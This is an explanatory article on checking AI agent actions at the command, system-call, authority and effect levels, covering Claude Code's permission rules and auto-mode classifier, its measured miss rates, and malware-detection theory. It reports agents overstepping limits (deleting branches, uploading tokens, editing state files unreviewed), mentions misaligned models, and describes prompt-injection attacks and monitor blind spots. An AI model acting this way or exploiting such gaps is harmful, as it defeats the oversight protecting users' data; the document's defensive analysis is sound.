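# Checking agent actions at the level of text, system calls or real-world effects

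## What an agent's action is and where it can be checked

An AI agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools and running commands. The model only produces text. Software around it, called a harness, turns this text into tool calls (structured requests to run a shell command, edit a file or send a message) and returns the results. Agents write and run code, administer machines and send messages in their users' names, so a wrong action can destroy files or disclose a secret before anybody notices. Developers therefore put checks between the model and the world. A check can examine the written command, a running program's requests to the operating system, the program's authority, or the resulting change. The information available to a check differs greatly among these four places.

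### From the model's output to the effect

Suppose a developer asks an agent to free disk space by clearing the build cache (the intermediate files a compiler keeps to avoid redoing work) and to post a short summary in the team's chat. The agent writes a script, `cleanup.py`, and runs it. The script deletes every file older than thirty days under a directory whose path it reads from a settings file. The path is one level too high, so the script also deletes some old datasets stored next to the cache. It then posts the last lines of the build log as its summary, and those lines contain a key to the company's cloud storage.

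*How tool use works*, a documentation page from Claude's developer, Anthropic, explains that the model emits a structured request and other software carries it out, so the model "never runs anything on its own." For shell commands, Anthropic's *Bash tool* specifies a request whose main field, `command`, holds the command as a string. Here the string is `python cleanup.py`. The harness passes it to a shell, a program that interprets typed commands. The harness controls this shell and keeps it running between calls, so a file that one call creates is still there for the next. In an example from the documentation, one call writes a script that fetches a joke and a later call runs the script by name.

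The shell then starts a new process, the Python interpreter, which opens `cleanup.py` and executes it. An ordinary process can reach the disk or the network only through system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. On Linux, the interpreter makes `openat` calls to open the script, the settings and the log, many `unlinkat` calls to remove files, a `connect` call to reach the chat service, and some writes to that connection. The kernel checks each request against the account's permissions and performs it if they allow it. The chat service, which runs on another company's machines, receives a message with a valid token and publishes it. The harness returns the script's printed output to the model. If that output is only "Freed 14 GB", the model gets no information about the datasets.

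| Where one looks | What is there in this case | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the tool call | `python cleanup.py` | The script's contents, the settings file, the list of files |
| System calls | File reads, several hundred deletions by path, one connection to the chat service | The developer's request, the value of each file, the message in readable form |
| Authority held | An account that may delete anything the developer may delete, and a chat token good for any text | Which part of this authority the task needed |
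| Effects | Cache and datasets gone, a storage key on show to the whole channel | Whether the developer wanted any of it |

Unlike the other three rows in this table, which are events, authority is a standing condition. The account could already delete the datasets before the agent wrote any code. One can examine and reduce authority even when there is no script to inspect.

Toyoda, Leung and U (2026) draw the same contrast for a single file read in *guardscope*, a framework for measuring which of an agent's actions a control really checks. A gateway, which sits between the harness and its tool servers, receives the request body, with the tool's name and the path. A check inside the harness has the name, the path and the session the call came from. A kernel-level control receives an `openat` event on that path, with the identity of the calling process and its parent, but nothing that links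 the event to a tool or a conversation. It also receives events from processes unrelated to the agent.

*Where Agent Defenses Fail* (Singh and Srinivasa, 2026) similarly compares a guard, which inspects proposed tool calls, with a sandbox, which limits the files and network destinations a process can reach. When the agent reads a file, the guard can check the path as the model wrote it, while the sandbox can check the path it resolves to. When the agent posts to a web service, the guard can check the service's name and the message body, but the sandbox can check only the destination socket. For a shell command, the guard can check the command string.

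### The reference monitor

The usual standard for judging such a check comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one machine, and the threat in the study was a user who has legitimate access and writes hostile programs. An agent is similar to that user because it also has valid credentials and writes its own code.

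Anderson's proposal was the reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every reference by any program to any data, program or device with a list of what is permitted. One can draw the list as a matrix, with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and the permitted operations in the cells. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism:

- It must be tamper-proof, since otherwise an attacker can alter it and its verdicts are worth nothing.
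- It must run on every reference. If some group of programs is exempt, those programs become part of the security apparatus and have to be tamper-proof and analysable themselves.
- It must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can establish that it works correctly in all cases, or even that it always runs.

The Honeywell 635, a commercial system of the time that ran the GCOS III operating system, shows how these requirements can conflict. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory, as a reference monitor would. But programs relied on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check suspended, so the check did not always run. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor creates a different problem, because GCOS III and its supporting software came to 200,000 to 300,000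 instructions, which Anderson considered far too many to analyze completely. Several penetration exercises against GCOS III had also already succeeded, so it was not resistant to tampering either.

Agent software today has some of the same faults. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) compare agents to operating systems, with the model as an untrusted user, the agent's runtime as the kernel, and tools as system calls. In the four open-source agents they examined (OpenClaw and three relatives), file access control runs at the same privilege level as the code that processes incoming messages, so an attacker who subverts that code is well placed to subvert the access control too. They also found security policies written as natural-language instructions to the model, which later text in the model's context can override.

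A language model used as a check cannot be a reference monitor by Anderson's definition, because a network with billions of parameters is too large to test completely. It may still be the best available judge of what a command means. Much simpler checks can also fall short. Anthropic's documentation includes a sample validator for shell commands, a few lines of code with a list of allowed programs, and calls it "a tripwire for obvious mistakes, not an enforcement boundary".

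Complete mediation is the requirement that no action reaches its target without passing the check. This is hard to achieve with agents because they can reach one target by many routes. *ZeroGate* (2026), on governed runtimes for agents, lists retries, alternative credentials, direct calls to a service's programming library, shell subprocesses and background workers among the routes that a check has to cover. Some developers wrap each tool function in a check, but *Stop Means Stop* (2026) points out that a single forgotten wrapper fails open and the effect goes through silently. Even a wrapped tool can pass an inspection of its parameters and then start child processes or use resources outside its declared scope because, as *AgentKernel* (2026) argues, a check at that level cannot see the tool's implementation.

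In the cleanup case, suppose the harness offers a dedicated tool for posting to chat, with a scanner that checks every message sent through it for keys. Even an excellent scanner wouldn't help, because `cleanup.py` opens its own connection to the chat service, so the scanner never runs. The harness records only two tool calls, one that wrote the script and one that ran it.

Checking below the tool interface helps with this, because the commands a tool passes to a shell, and the subprocesses that follow, remain visible there. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces policies for agents in the operating system for this reason. However, a kernel-level control observes only the operations that somebody has attached it to. Toyoda and colleagues count 15 paths from a model's decision to its effect and find that none of their designs can check all of them.

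### The semantic gap

Checks at lower levels also capture less of what an action means for the user. The semantic gap is the difference between that meaning and what a check observes, such as the opening of a file. In *AgentSight*, which presents a tool for recording both an agent's exchanges with its model and its system calls, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025) give the example of an agent told to find and fix a bug in an authentication module. At the kernel, this task appears as some file reads through `openat2`, followed by the launch of a compiler and then a test run through `execve`. They argue that a monitor with only these events cannot tell an agent working on a harmless analysis script from a hijacked one producing malware.

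A single system call seldom shows that an action is harmful. *AgenticOS* (2026), a proposal for an operating system built around declared intentions, describes calls such as `open`, `write` and `connect` as neutral in isolation and extremely powerful in combination. In the cleanup script, reading the log is harmless and the developer asked for the connection to the chat service, but the script does harm by sending about forty characters from the log to that service.

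A text-level check, which decides from the written command or tool call before it runs, has the opposite problem. It may have the developer's full request and a script name that seems to describe the job accurately, but it has no list of the files the script would touch.

### Histories that look the same to a check

*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) states this problem formally and presents a runtime that holds back an agent's effects until it has validated the task as a whole. The motivating example resembles the cleanup case. An agent investigating an outage reads logs that contain an API key, summarises them, writes a note and prepares a message for the on-call channel. Each step has a good justification, and the problem appears only when one follows the key from the log into the summary and then into the message.

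One model represents an agent's run as a history $H = \langle e_1, e_2, \ldots \rangle$. Each event is an observation, a decision, a tool call, a result, a change of state, an approval or an external effect. Whether an effect is allowed at time $t$ depends on the constraints $C_t = (I_t, A_t, P_t)$. Here $I_t$ stands for what the user wants at that moment, $A_t$ for what the agent has permission to do, and $P_t$ for the system's policy. A history is a violation if some effect in it becomes durable or externally visible without satisfying these constraints.

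No check has the whole history. A check $M$ has only a projection of it, written $\pi_M(H_{\le t})$: whatever part of the run has reached $M$ by time $t$. Two histories look the same to $M$ if both give it the same projection, and the sign $\equiv_M$ stands for this relation:

$$\pi_M(H) = \pi_M(H') \iff H \equiv_M H'$$

If $H$ is a violation, $H'$ is legitimate and $H \equiv_M H'$, then $M$ cannot reliably decide whether the effect should go ahead. A deterministic check gives the same verdict on equal inputs, so it either lets the violation through or blocks the legitimate action. A randomized check that blocks with probability $p$ does so in both histories, so its false-negative rate on the violation is $1-p$ and its false-positive rate on the legitimate action is $p$, which add up to 1 for every $p$. The same limit applies to a cleverer rule or a larger model in the same position.

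For `cleanup.py` it is easy to write down such pairs.

A check that receives only the current command cannot distinguish between a script that clears the cache and one that clears the developer's home directory if both are run with `python cleanup.py`. The obvious fix is to also give the check the earlier tool call in which the agent wrote the script. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which explains how the company's coding agent can run without asking permission at every step, describes a model-based check that works this way. The check is instructed to judge an action by its real-world impact, not its surface text, so when the agent writes a payload to a file and then runs the file, the check evaluates the payload.

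That separates the first pair of histories, but not a second pair in which the script is identical and only the settings file that supplies its path differs. The tool calls are then identical, yet the datasets survive in only one history. A text-level check would also have to read the settings file and be sure that nothing changes it between the check and the run. *ZeroGate* sets a related requirement for every kind of gate, that the final bytes of an action stay bound to the decision until dispatch.

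A kernel-level check can handle either pair because it has access to the paths of the deleted files, but it has no access to intent. Suppose that in one history the developer had added "and get rid of the old datasets while you're at it". The same deletions, on the same paths and in the same order, would then be legitimate. Whether a history is a violation depends partly on $I_t$, which even a complete record of system calls does not contain.

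The last pair is two versions of the message, one with a summary that contains the key and one with a summary that doesn't. Both go to the same chat service over an encrypted connection, so a check on destinations can't distinguish them. As Singh and Srinivasa write, "destination authorization is not payload authorization". The encrypted lengths will probably differ slightly, but that is a poor basis for a rule.

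The result concerns particular pairs of histories and does not show how common they are. A check with a narrow projection can have a low error rate if most harmful commands look harmful. Designers sometimes narrow the projection on purpose. Anthropic withholds tool results from its model-based check so that hostile text in a web page cannot influence the verdict. As a result, if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the check cannot tell whether the agent got the job's identifier from a query or made it up. If two histories collide, a better judge in the same place still cannot tell them apart. The designer has to supply more of the history, wait until more of it exists, or make the harmful version impossible, for instance by giving the script an account that has no permission to delete the datasets.

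### Four causes of harm

How often a check encounters such pairs depends partly on whether someone is trying to produce them. Anthropic distinguishes four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action.

The first cause is overeagerness, where the agent understands the goal but goes further towards it than the user would approve, for example by using a credential it happened to find. In incidents Anthropic logged internally, agents deleted remote git branches after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's GitHub token to an internal compute cluster, and attempted migrations against a production database. Anthropic attributes all three to overeagerness. In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges how far an action reaches, taking a shared resource for a test resource or somebody else's branch for its own. In prompt injection, planted instructions redirect the agent from the user's task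 to an attacker's. The last cause is a misaligned model, which pursues a goal of its own. Anthropic wrote that it was not seeing this in practice, but that was when the check ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, several generations of models ago.

The loss of the datasets could fall under any of these. The agent may have widened the path to free more space because the datasets were large, or it may have misread the directory layout. Somebody may have planted the wrong path, or the model may have been aiming to destroy the data.

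Anthropic holds that the defence is the same in all four cases, which is to block the action whatever produced it. That seems right for a single decision, but the cause matters when choosing where to put a check, because only some causes give anyone a reason to hide the action. An overeager agent has no reason for obfuscation, which means writing an action so that its form no longer shows what it does. Anthropic observes that overeager cases contain no hostile reasoning and look like reasonable problem-solving carried past what the user authorised. A mistaken agent has no reason to hide its action either, and would write the wrong path in plain view. With these two causes, the text is often legible enough, and the hard part is deciding whether the user's words cover the action.

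An attacker who plants instructions can choose them so that the resulting command looks like part of the job, and a misaligned model could choose its own wording with the same aim. Either adversary would deliberately look for a harmful action that looks the same to the check as a harmless one, whereas an overeager agent would produce such a match only by accident. A check's error rate on overeager agents is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work against an attacker.

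A text-level check can miss what a command does even when nobody is trying to hide it. Programmers routinely put code in a file and run the file by name. If the check covers only the current command, `python cleanup.py` conceals the code as well as a deliberate disguise would.

### Indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is indirect when the attacker plants instructions in content the agent will read, such as a web page, a README file or a tool's output, instead of sending them to the agent directly. It works because a language model receives the user's request and the fetched content as one stream of text, and nothing in the stream reliably marks which parts have authority. Pirch and colleagues found that all four of their agents put trusted and untrusted data into one context, which they regard as a breach of the old principle that separate processes should have separate memory.

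Zheng and colleagues staged an attack of this kind by asking a software agent to download and build a C project whose README led to a web page with a hidden prompt. The agent sent the machine's account file to an outside server, using a command that looked like a build step. Their monitor recorded 521 events, merged them into 37, and gave the trace to a second language model, which concluded that the agent's actions did not fit its stated goal. This result supports the idea that the combined trace held enough information to expose the attack. However, the test covered only one attack and did not count false alarms, so it does not show how well such a monitor would work in everyday use.

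Singh and Srinivasa built their experiments around a case that is harder to catch by checking destinations, because it involves no outside server. A coding agent has to upload a status report to an approved service. An injected instruction makes it send the contents of the environment file, where programs commonly keep their keys, to the same service. Singh and Srinivasa describe this as partly a failure of complete mediation and partly a confused deputy problem, in which a program misuses its legitimate authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Forbidding the agent to read the file would have stopped the attack, but they deliberately let the agent read it because agents have legitimate reasons to read configuration.

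The key could have got into the cleanup summary this way. Anyone able to get a line of text into the build log, perhaps through a package that prints a message when it compiles, could use that line to ask the agent to include the whole log in the summary. The agent would then post to the right channel with the right token, as the developer had asked.

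## Checking the text of commands and tool calls

The easiest place to check an action is the harness, which already has each command as a string and can refuse it before it runs. A check there can also use the user's request, which the lower layers don't have. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, uses both fixed rules and a language model that judges individual actions in its harness. Anthropic has published how both work and how often the model misjudges an action.

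### Allow, ask and deny rules

A rule in Claude Code consists of a tool's name followed by a pattern for its input in brackets, where an asterisk stands for any text. One example in Anthropic's *Configure permissions* allows `Bash(npm run *)` and `Bash(git commit *)` and denies `Bash(git push *)`. The agent can then run the project's scripts and record changes without asking, but the harness blocks it from pushing them to a server. Users can also write ask rules, which always bring up a request for approval. The harness enforces all of these rules, whereas instructions in the prompt affect only what the model attempts.

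For each call, the harness checks the deny rules, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and stops at the first match, regardless of how specific the rules are. An allow rule therefore can't make an exception to a deny rule. If someone denies `Bash(aws *)`, which covers every command to Amazon's cloud, allowing `Bash(aws s3 ls)` has no effect. For files, users can write the exception into the deny list itself, for example to block every file ending in `.env` except `sample.env`. A deny rule that names a whole tool removes the tool from the model's context, so the model can't choose to call it.

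One shell line can contain several commands, and a harness that checked only the start of the line would approve whatever came after. Claude Code therefore splits the line at separators such as `&&`, `;` and the pipe symbol. The line runs without a prompt only if every part is allowed, and a single denied part blocks the whole line, even inside a loop. Deny rules also match more easily than allow rules. If a command sets an environment variable first, a deny rule still matches, but an allow rule matches only if the variable is on a list of safe ones. If a path is a symbolic link (a file that points to another file), an allow rule must match both the link and its target, but a deny rule needs to match only one of them. The harness asks the user when it cannot parse a command or when the command is longer than 10,000 characters.

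Checking the text of a command has limits. Anthropic calls patterns that constrain a command's arguments fragile. A rule meant to let the download program `curl` fetch only from GitHub fails when the options are merely reordered, and it cannot account for an address held in a variable or a server that redirects the request. Anthropic writes in its current documentation that a deny or ask rule covers the form in which the model usually writes a command and "isn't a security boundary around the program". A rule against reading a file applies to the agent's own file tools and to shell commands the harness recognises, such as `cat`, but not to a Python script that opens the file itself.

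A rule against `rm`, the usual command for deleting files, would not match the script `cleanup.py`, which deletes files without calling `rm`.

UT Austin's *Permissions and sandboxing*, a set of course slides, describes deny patterns as guardrails against accidents. It includes the instructor's own settings, which allow every shell command except about twenty known to be disastrous. The slides tell students not to start with these settings, because the instructor relies mainly on pushing all important work to a server and reviewing every change. A short deny list is still worth having because it takes almost no effort to set up, and an agent that is merely mistaken will usually write a dangerous command in its ordinary form.

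### Why a string does not determine its effect

Someone who read all of `cleanup.py` would still not see the path in its settings file, and many scripts similarly depend on information outside their own text. *From Ahead-of- to Just-in-Time and Back Again* (Lazarek, Jung and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in the Linux updater of Steam, a video game store, that wiped several users' file systems. The updater worked out its own directory from the path used to start the script, stored it in a variable, and later ran `rm -fr "$STEAMROOT"/*` to delete everything beneath it. If that path named no directory, the variable stayed empty and the command became `rm -fr /*`, which deletes every file the user has permission to write.

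The updater's text was identical on the machines where it worked and the machines it wiped. The shell fills in variables, file names and the output of other commands only when it reaches them, and separate programs whose code is not in the script do much of the work.

Most shell programmers who check their scripts use ShellCheck, which looks for suspicious patterns in the text. It warns about the Steam line, so Lazarek and colleagues tested it on two repairs that differ by one character. The first repair can never delete from the root directory, while the second can delete only from there. ShellCheck did not detect that the first was safe or that the second was dangerous.

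Their alternative is symbolic execution. The analyser steps through the script using symbols that each stand for every value a variable might have. Where a command might succeed or fail and the script's behaviour depends on the outcome, the analysis splits into two paths and records what must be true on each. At a deletion, the analyser uses a solver to check whether the target could be a critical directory on any path. In the Steam script, a variable is empty on the path where the change of directory fails, and the analyser reports this.

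Lazarek, Lamprou and colleagues present this analyser, SaSh, in *Ahead-of-time Analysis of Shell Program Effects*. On 61 real programs with 116 documented bugs, SaSh found 115, 97 of them within a second. ShellCheck gave a relevant warning for 42. When the researchers rewrote the programs containing those 42 bugs, changing the text but not the behaviour, SaSh caught all 42 and ShellCheck caught none. SaSh also raised no false alarms on the repaired programs. These results probably overstate SaSh's accuracy somewhat, because the researchers drew up its eight classes of misbehaviour by reviewing the same benchmark. SaSh also found 70 previously unknown bugs in 44 open-source projects, including PyTorch and Kubernetes, which is more impressive, though nobody knows how many it missed there.

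SaSh would leave gaps if it were used to check agents. It assumes that commands succeed unless the script tests for failure, and it follows most loops for only three iterations. It treats a command without a specification as having no known effect, and the researchers have written specifications by hand for only a small set of commands. These choices are sensible for finding accidents but would be poor against an adversary. No analyser can be complete, because what an arbitrary program will do is undecidable. The 2025 paper therefore proposes monitoring the script at run time wherever the analysis is inconclusive.

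The one bug SaSh missed was in a Debian installation script that, when asked to print a list of packages, also deleted the directory the user had named. SaSh can model that deletion, but scripts often delete directories that users name, and whether this deletion was a mistake depends on what the user wanted.

### How auto mode decides

Auto mode brings the user's wishes into the decision by letting a language model, the classifier, approve or block actions in the user's place. Anthropic made it the default on most Claude Code plans in August 2026. According to the current documentation from Anthropic, each action goes through these steps:

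1. The harness applies the user's own rules. When auto mode starts, it sets aside allow rules broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one for every Python command, because they would keep the most dangerous commands away from the classifier.
2. Read-only actions and file edits inside the working directory go ahead without review, except for edits to a few protected paths. Anthropic's reasons are that review would slow down routine coding and that users can inspect edits through version control.
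3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and the starting of subagents, which are further agents that take on part of the task.
4. The classifier's first stage answers yes or no in a single token, under an instruction to err towards blocking. If it does not flag the action, the action runs.
5. If it does, a second stage gets the same input with an instruction to reason carefully, and its verdict stands.
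6. After a block, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user.

The classifier's prompt contains more than twenty block rules, which cover destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no basis to trust, bypassing review, and interfering with other people's resources. The classifier checks an action against these rules, then against a short list of exceptions, and then against what the user authorised. It interprets authorisation narrowly, so it treats "Can we fix this?" as a question, not as permission to act.

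The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and the agent's tool calls other than simple lookups. It doesn't receive the agent's prose, because the agent might argue that an action is safe or that the user implicitly approved it. It doesn't receive tool results either, because an attacker's text would come in through them. A separate probe scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if they look like an attempt to hijack it.

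When Anthropic added the prose and the tool results, the classifier did worse on a test set of overeager actions, perhaps because a longer transcript can contain more of the agent's own framing. Removing the user's messages gave the lowest miss rate of any combination, but the classifier then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

### Anthropic's error rates

Anthropic tested the classifier on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, many of which used obfuscation.

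| | Real calls blocked wrongly | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages object, so the second stage can remove false alarms but can never recover a miss. If the first stage misses a share $m_1$ of dangerous actions, and the second stage clears a share $m_2$ of those that reach it, the total share missed is

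$$m = m_1 + (1 - m_1)\,m_2$$

With $m_1 = 6.6\%$ and $m = 17\%$, $m_2$ is about 11%. For the synthetic leaks, it is about 4%. But the second stage removes roughly 95% of the first stage's false alarms. That is probably worthwhile for a product that people would otherwise turn off, although a team guarding something irreplaceable might prefer the first stage alone.

The 17% is about nine of 52 actions, so the 95% confidence interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it later, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

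In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the dangerous action, such as a deletion or a force-push (a push that overwrites the shared history), but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for work on a pull request, a proposed set of changes, but hasn't mentioned overwriting history. According to Anthropic, the classifier finds apparent approval but doesn't check whether it covers everything the action does. Attempts to fix this by rewording the prompt had drawbacks that outweighed the gains.

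So the classifier's typical mistake is about intent, as SaSh's one miss was, but the classifier had the relevant words in its input and inferred too much from them.

### Human approval and approval fatigue

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends on how well people do when they approve commands themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most prompts concern harmless commands, so that rate alone proves little about how well users review them. Users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they do push back when a decision seems worth their attention. Many also avoid the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

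Anthropic also paid for an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, who worked on a coding task in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%).

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after fifty or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. The testers' decline, known as approval fatigue, suggests that asking people more often can make each answer less reliable.

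The testers stopped only six commands that auto mode let through, so this kind of human review would have added almost nothing to auto mode. If the testers and auto mode had both reviewed every command, together they would have blocked 943, or 89.6%.

However, the testers were not protecting their own code, and a developer whose production database was at risk might read prompts more closely. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, which favours a classifier that recognises danger well but has more trouble recognising consent. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

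A comparison of real sessions supports the same conclusion. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety pipeline had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so part of the gap may come from the kind of work people do in each, and because a model graded the harm.

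### Tests with deliberate attacks

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding sessions for Anthropic. It shared the successful ones, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context, such as whether a repository is public. Apollo then tested the new version on attacks Anthropic had no access to. It caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Because the classifier improved on attacks Anthropic hadn't seen, the gain probably reflects better information and not just tuning to Apollo's examples.

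Anthropic also commissioned another firm, Trajectory Labs, to run 72 indirect prompt injection scenarios ten times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in the comparable mode of OpenAI's Codex agent.

The zero result is weaker evidence for auto mode than it seems. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to block. The ten runs of each scenario are not independent, so the effective sample size is closer to 72. Trajectory Labs had also optimised the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

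Willison (2026), a software developer who had predicted a security disaster for coding agents that year, wrote that he would love to believe the result but wanted more independent confirmation. Crosley (2026) recounts in *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* that later in August a researcher named Rehberger reported attacks on Claude Opus 5 in auto mode that worked in three or four runs out of five. These samples are tiny, but even a few successes show that a determined attacker's true success rate is not zero.

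Anthropic ran or commissioned every evaluation so far except Rehberger's, and it chose what to measure. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the company published unflattering ones too.

### An independent stress test

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a harder problem with 128 prompts for routine operations work: deleting old git branches, cancelling jobs on a computing cluster, restarting services and removing stored files. Each prompt made the general aim clear, but the prompts varied in how precisely they named the target, how many objects the request might cover and how much was at stake. A fixed policy determined which objects the user had authorised. For example, "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812" authorised cancelling one particular job, but not a similarly named job belonging to somebody else.

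The agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode let through 81.0% of the unauthorised ones.

| Route of the action | Unauthorised actions let through | Authorised actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Through the classifier | 64 of 91 (70.3%) | 22 of 69 (31.9%) |
| File edits without review | 51 of 51 (100%) | 0 of 42 (0%) |
| All | 115 of 142 (81.0%) | 22 of 111 (19.8%) |

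The 81% and 17% figures can both be right, partly because of coverage. Each test environment kept its state in files inside the project directory. When the agent could not find the usual command for a job, it often edited the state file directly, and auto mode does not send such edits to the classifier. The agent was using the tool it had and wasn't trying to evade anything. Because of these edits, even a perfect classifier would have let through 51 of the 142 unauthorised actions, or 36%. This is a failure of complete mediation, and the current documentation still lists edits in the working directory as exempt.

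The choice of cases explains much of the remaining difference. Anthropic's 52 actions were cases of overreach that somebody had noticed in everyday work. Ji and colleagues deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. They stress that the two rates are not comparable and that theirs should not be used to estimate performance on ordinary traffic.

The classifier also lacked information that the policy used. Its transcript contains "my stale job" and a command that cancels a job by name, but not the query result that lists the owners. Ji and colleagues conclude that checking authorisation properly would require facts about the environment, which the classifier by design does not receive. Without these facts, the classifier seems to have relied on how sweeping a command looked. It was more likely to stop a batch deletion than the deletion of one wrong branch, although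 differences between the tasks account for part of this pattern.

Missing information can't be the whole explanation, though, because misses didn't drop sharply when the user gave an explicit command. The miss rate was 80.8% for the most explicit prompts and 87.8% for the vaguest, with no steady trend in between.

The classifier was stricter, but not much more accurate, when the request concerned production systems or other high-impact targets. It wrongly blocked 34.8% of authorised actions, up from 9.2%, while its miss rate fell only from 88.1% to 74.7%. Auto mode raised the number of tasks the agent completed safely from 38 to 42 out of 128.

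The study has several limitations. It used synthetic environments with stand-ins for the real command-line tools, which may have led the agent to edit files more often than it would in practice. It ran each prompt only once. A language model labelled the actions, and a human checker agreed with it on 44 of 50. The tests date from April 2026, before Anthropic gave the classifier more context. No one has published a human miss rate on the same tasks, and people who approve permission requests by reflex might well do no better than the classifier.

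### Giving the check some state

Several of Anthropic's later changes supply facts that the command text leaves out. Before a push or a pull request, auto mode now checks whether the destination is public, private or trusted, because the same `git push` can be routine or a leak depending on where it goes. It trusts the remote repositories that existed when the session started, but not ones the agent adds later. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, the harness runs `git status` and shows the classifier whether there is any. Organisations can also list their own repositories, storage and domains in auto mode's settings so that the classifier stops treating them as external.

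These facts come from the harness or from settings that the user or an administrator controls, not from web pages or other content the agent reads. They therefore give the classifier more of the history without exposing it again to the injected text that Anthropic removed tool results to avoid.

Auto mode blocks a forced recursive deletion such as `rm -rf "$VAR"` if the variable's value does not appear in the transcript. The block lifts when the user names the exact path or the agent writes the resolved path into the command, because the text then shows what would be deleted. The command in the Steam updater, which has an asterisk directly under the variable in the path, falls under a separate rule for critical paths, and no allow rule can approve it.

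The rules on consent have also become stricter. To lift a block, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" is not enough unless the user also names the branch. An approval normally covers one action. The classifier also applies prohibitions such as "don't push", but it rereads them from the conversation every time, so one can be lost when the harness shortens a long transcript. For a firm guarantee, Anthropic recommends a deny rule, which has the same limits as other text matching.

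In the cleanup case, the classifier could flag `cleanup.py` for deleting files by age, which auto mode blocks by default in shared cache directories, or for posting raw log lines to a chat channel. If the agent wrote the resolved path into the script instead of leaving it in the settings file, the classifier would have the directory's name but not a list of its contents.

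## Evidence from malware detection on reading code and watching it run

Antivirus developers have worked for about four decades on whether to let an unfamiliar program run, which is much like the question about `cleanup.py`. They can read the program's code or run it and watch. Researchers have tested both approaches on hundreds of thousands of programs, and some have also measured what happens once an attacker adapts.

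### Four ways to detect malware

Malware is software that carries out an attacker's harmful intent. A signature scanner looks for it by comparing a file's bytes with sequences from known malware. This is fast and rarely wrong about familiar files, but it reveals little about new ones. Static analysis also examines the file without running it, either trying to work out what the instructions would do or extracting features, such as text strings and library function names, for a machine-learning classifier. Behavioural detection, also called dynamic analysis, uses a record of what the program did while running, such as the files it opened, the processes it started and the settings it changed. Detection by effect examines the data rather than the program, for instance to check whether someone's documents have turned into unreadable bytes.

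Kaya, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe how commercial products chain these methods together in *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem*. Blocklists and signatures come first, then static classifiers, and a program reaches the behavioural detector only if the earlier stages could not classify it. By then it is already running on the user's machine, because testing it in a sandbox first would delay the user too long.

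### Why no program detects every virus

Cohen (1987), in *Computer Viruses*, defined a virus as a program that can modify other programs to include a copy of itself, possibly an altered one. He had already argued, in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984), that no procedure can recognise all such programs without error. The argument goes by contradiction:

1. Suppose a procedure $D$ takes any program and always answers correctly whether it is a virus.
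2. Write a program $C$ that contains $D$ and applies it to $C$'s own code.
3. If $D$ answers "virus", $C$ infects nothing. $C$ is then not a virus, and $D$ was wrong.
4. If $D$ answers "not a virus", $C$ infects another program. $C$ is then a virus, and $D$ was wrong again.
5. Both possible answers are wrong, so $D$ cannot exist.

Evans, in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, reaches the same result from the halting problem, the question of whether a given program ever finishes. For any program $P$, Evans constructs a new program that runs $P$ and then infects a file. Everything $P$ writes is redirected to a throwaway copy of the file system, so $P$ itself infects nothing, and the new program is a virus exactly when $P$ finishes. A perfect virus detector would therefore solve the halting problem, which Turing proved no program can do. Similar arguments apply to detecting almost any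 interesting behaviour, including "deletes something outside the build cache".

Watching the program run does not solve the problem. Cohen pointed out that a compiler that compiles a new version of itself fits the definition of a virus, although compilers can legitimately do this. Whether a particular run is an attack depends on the compiler's input, so a detector would face the same problem again, because it would have to judge that input by its appearance.

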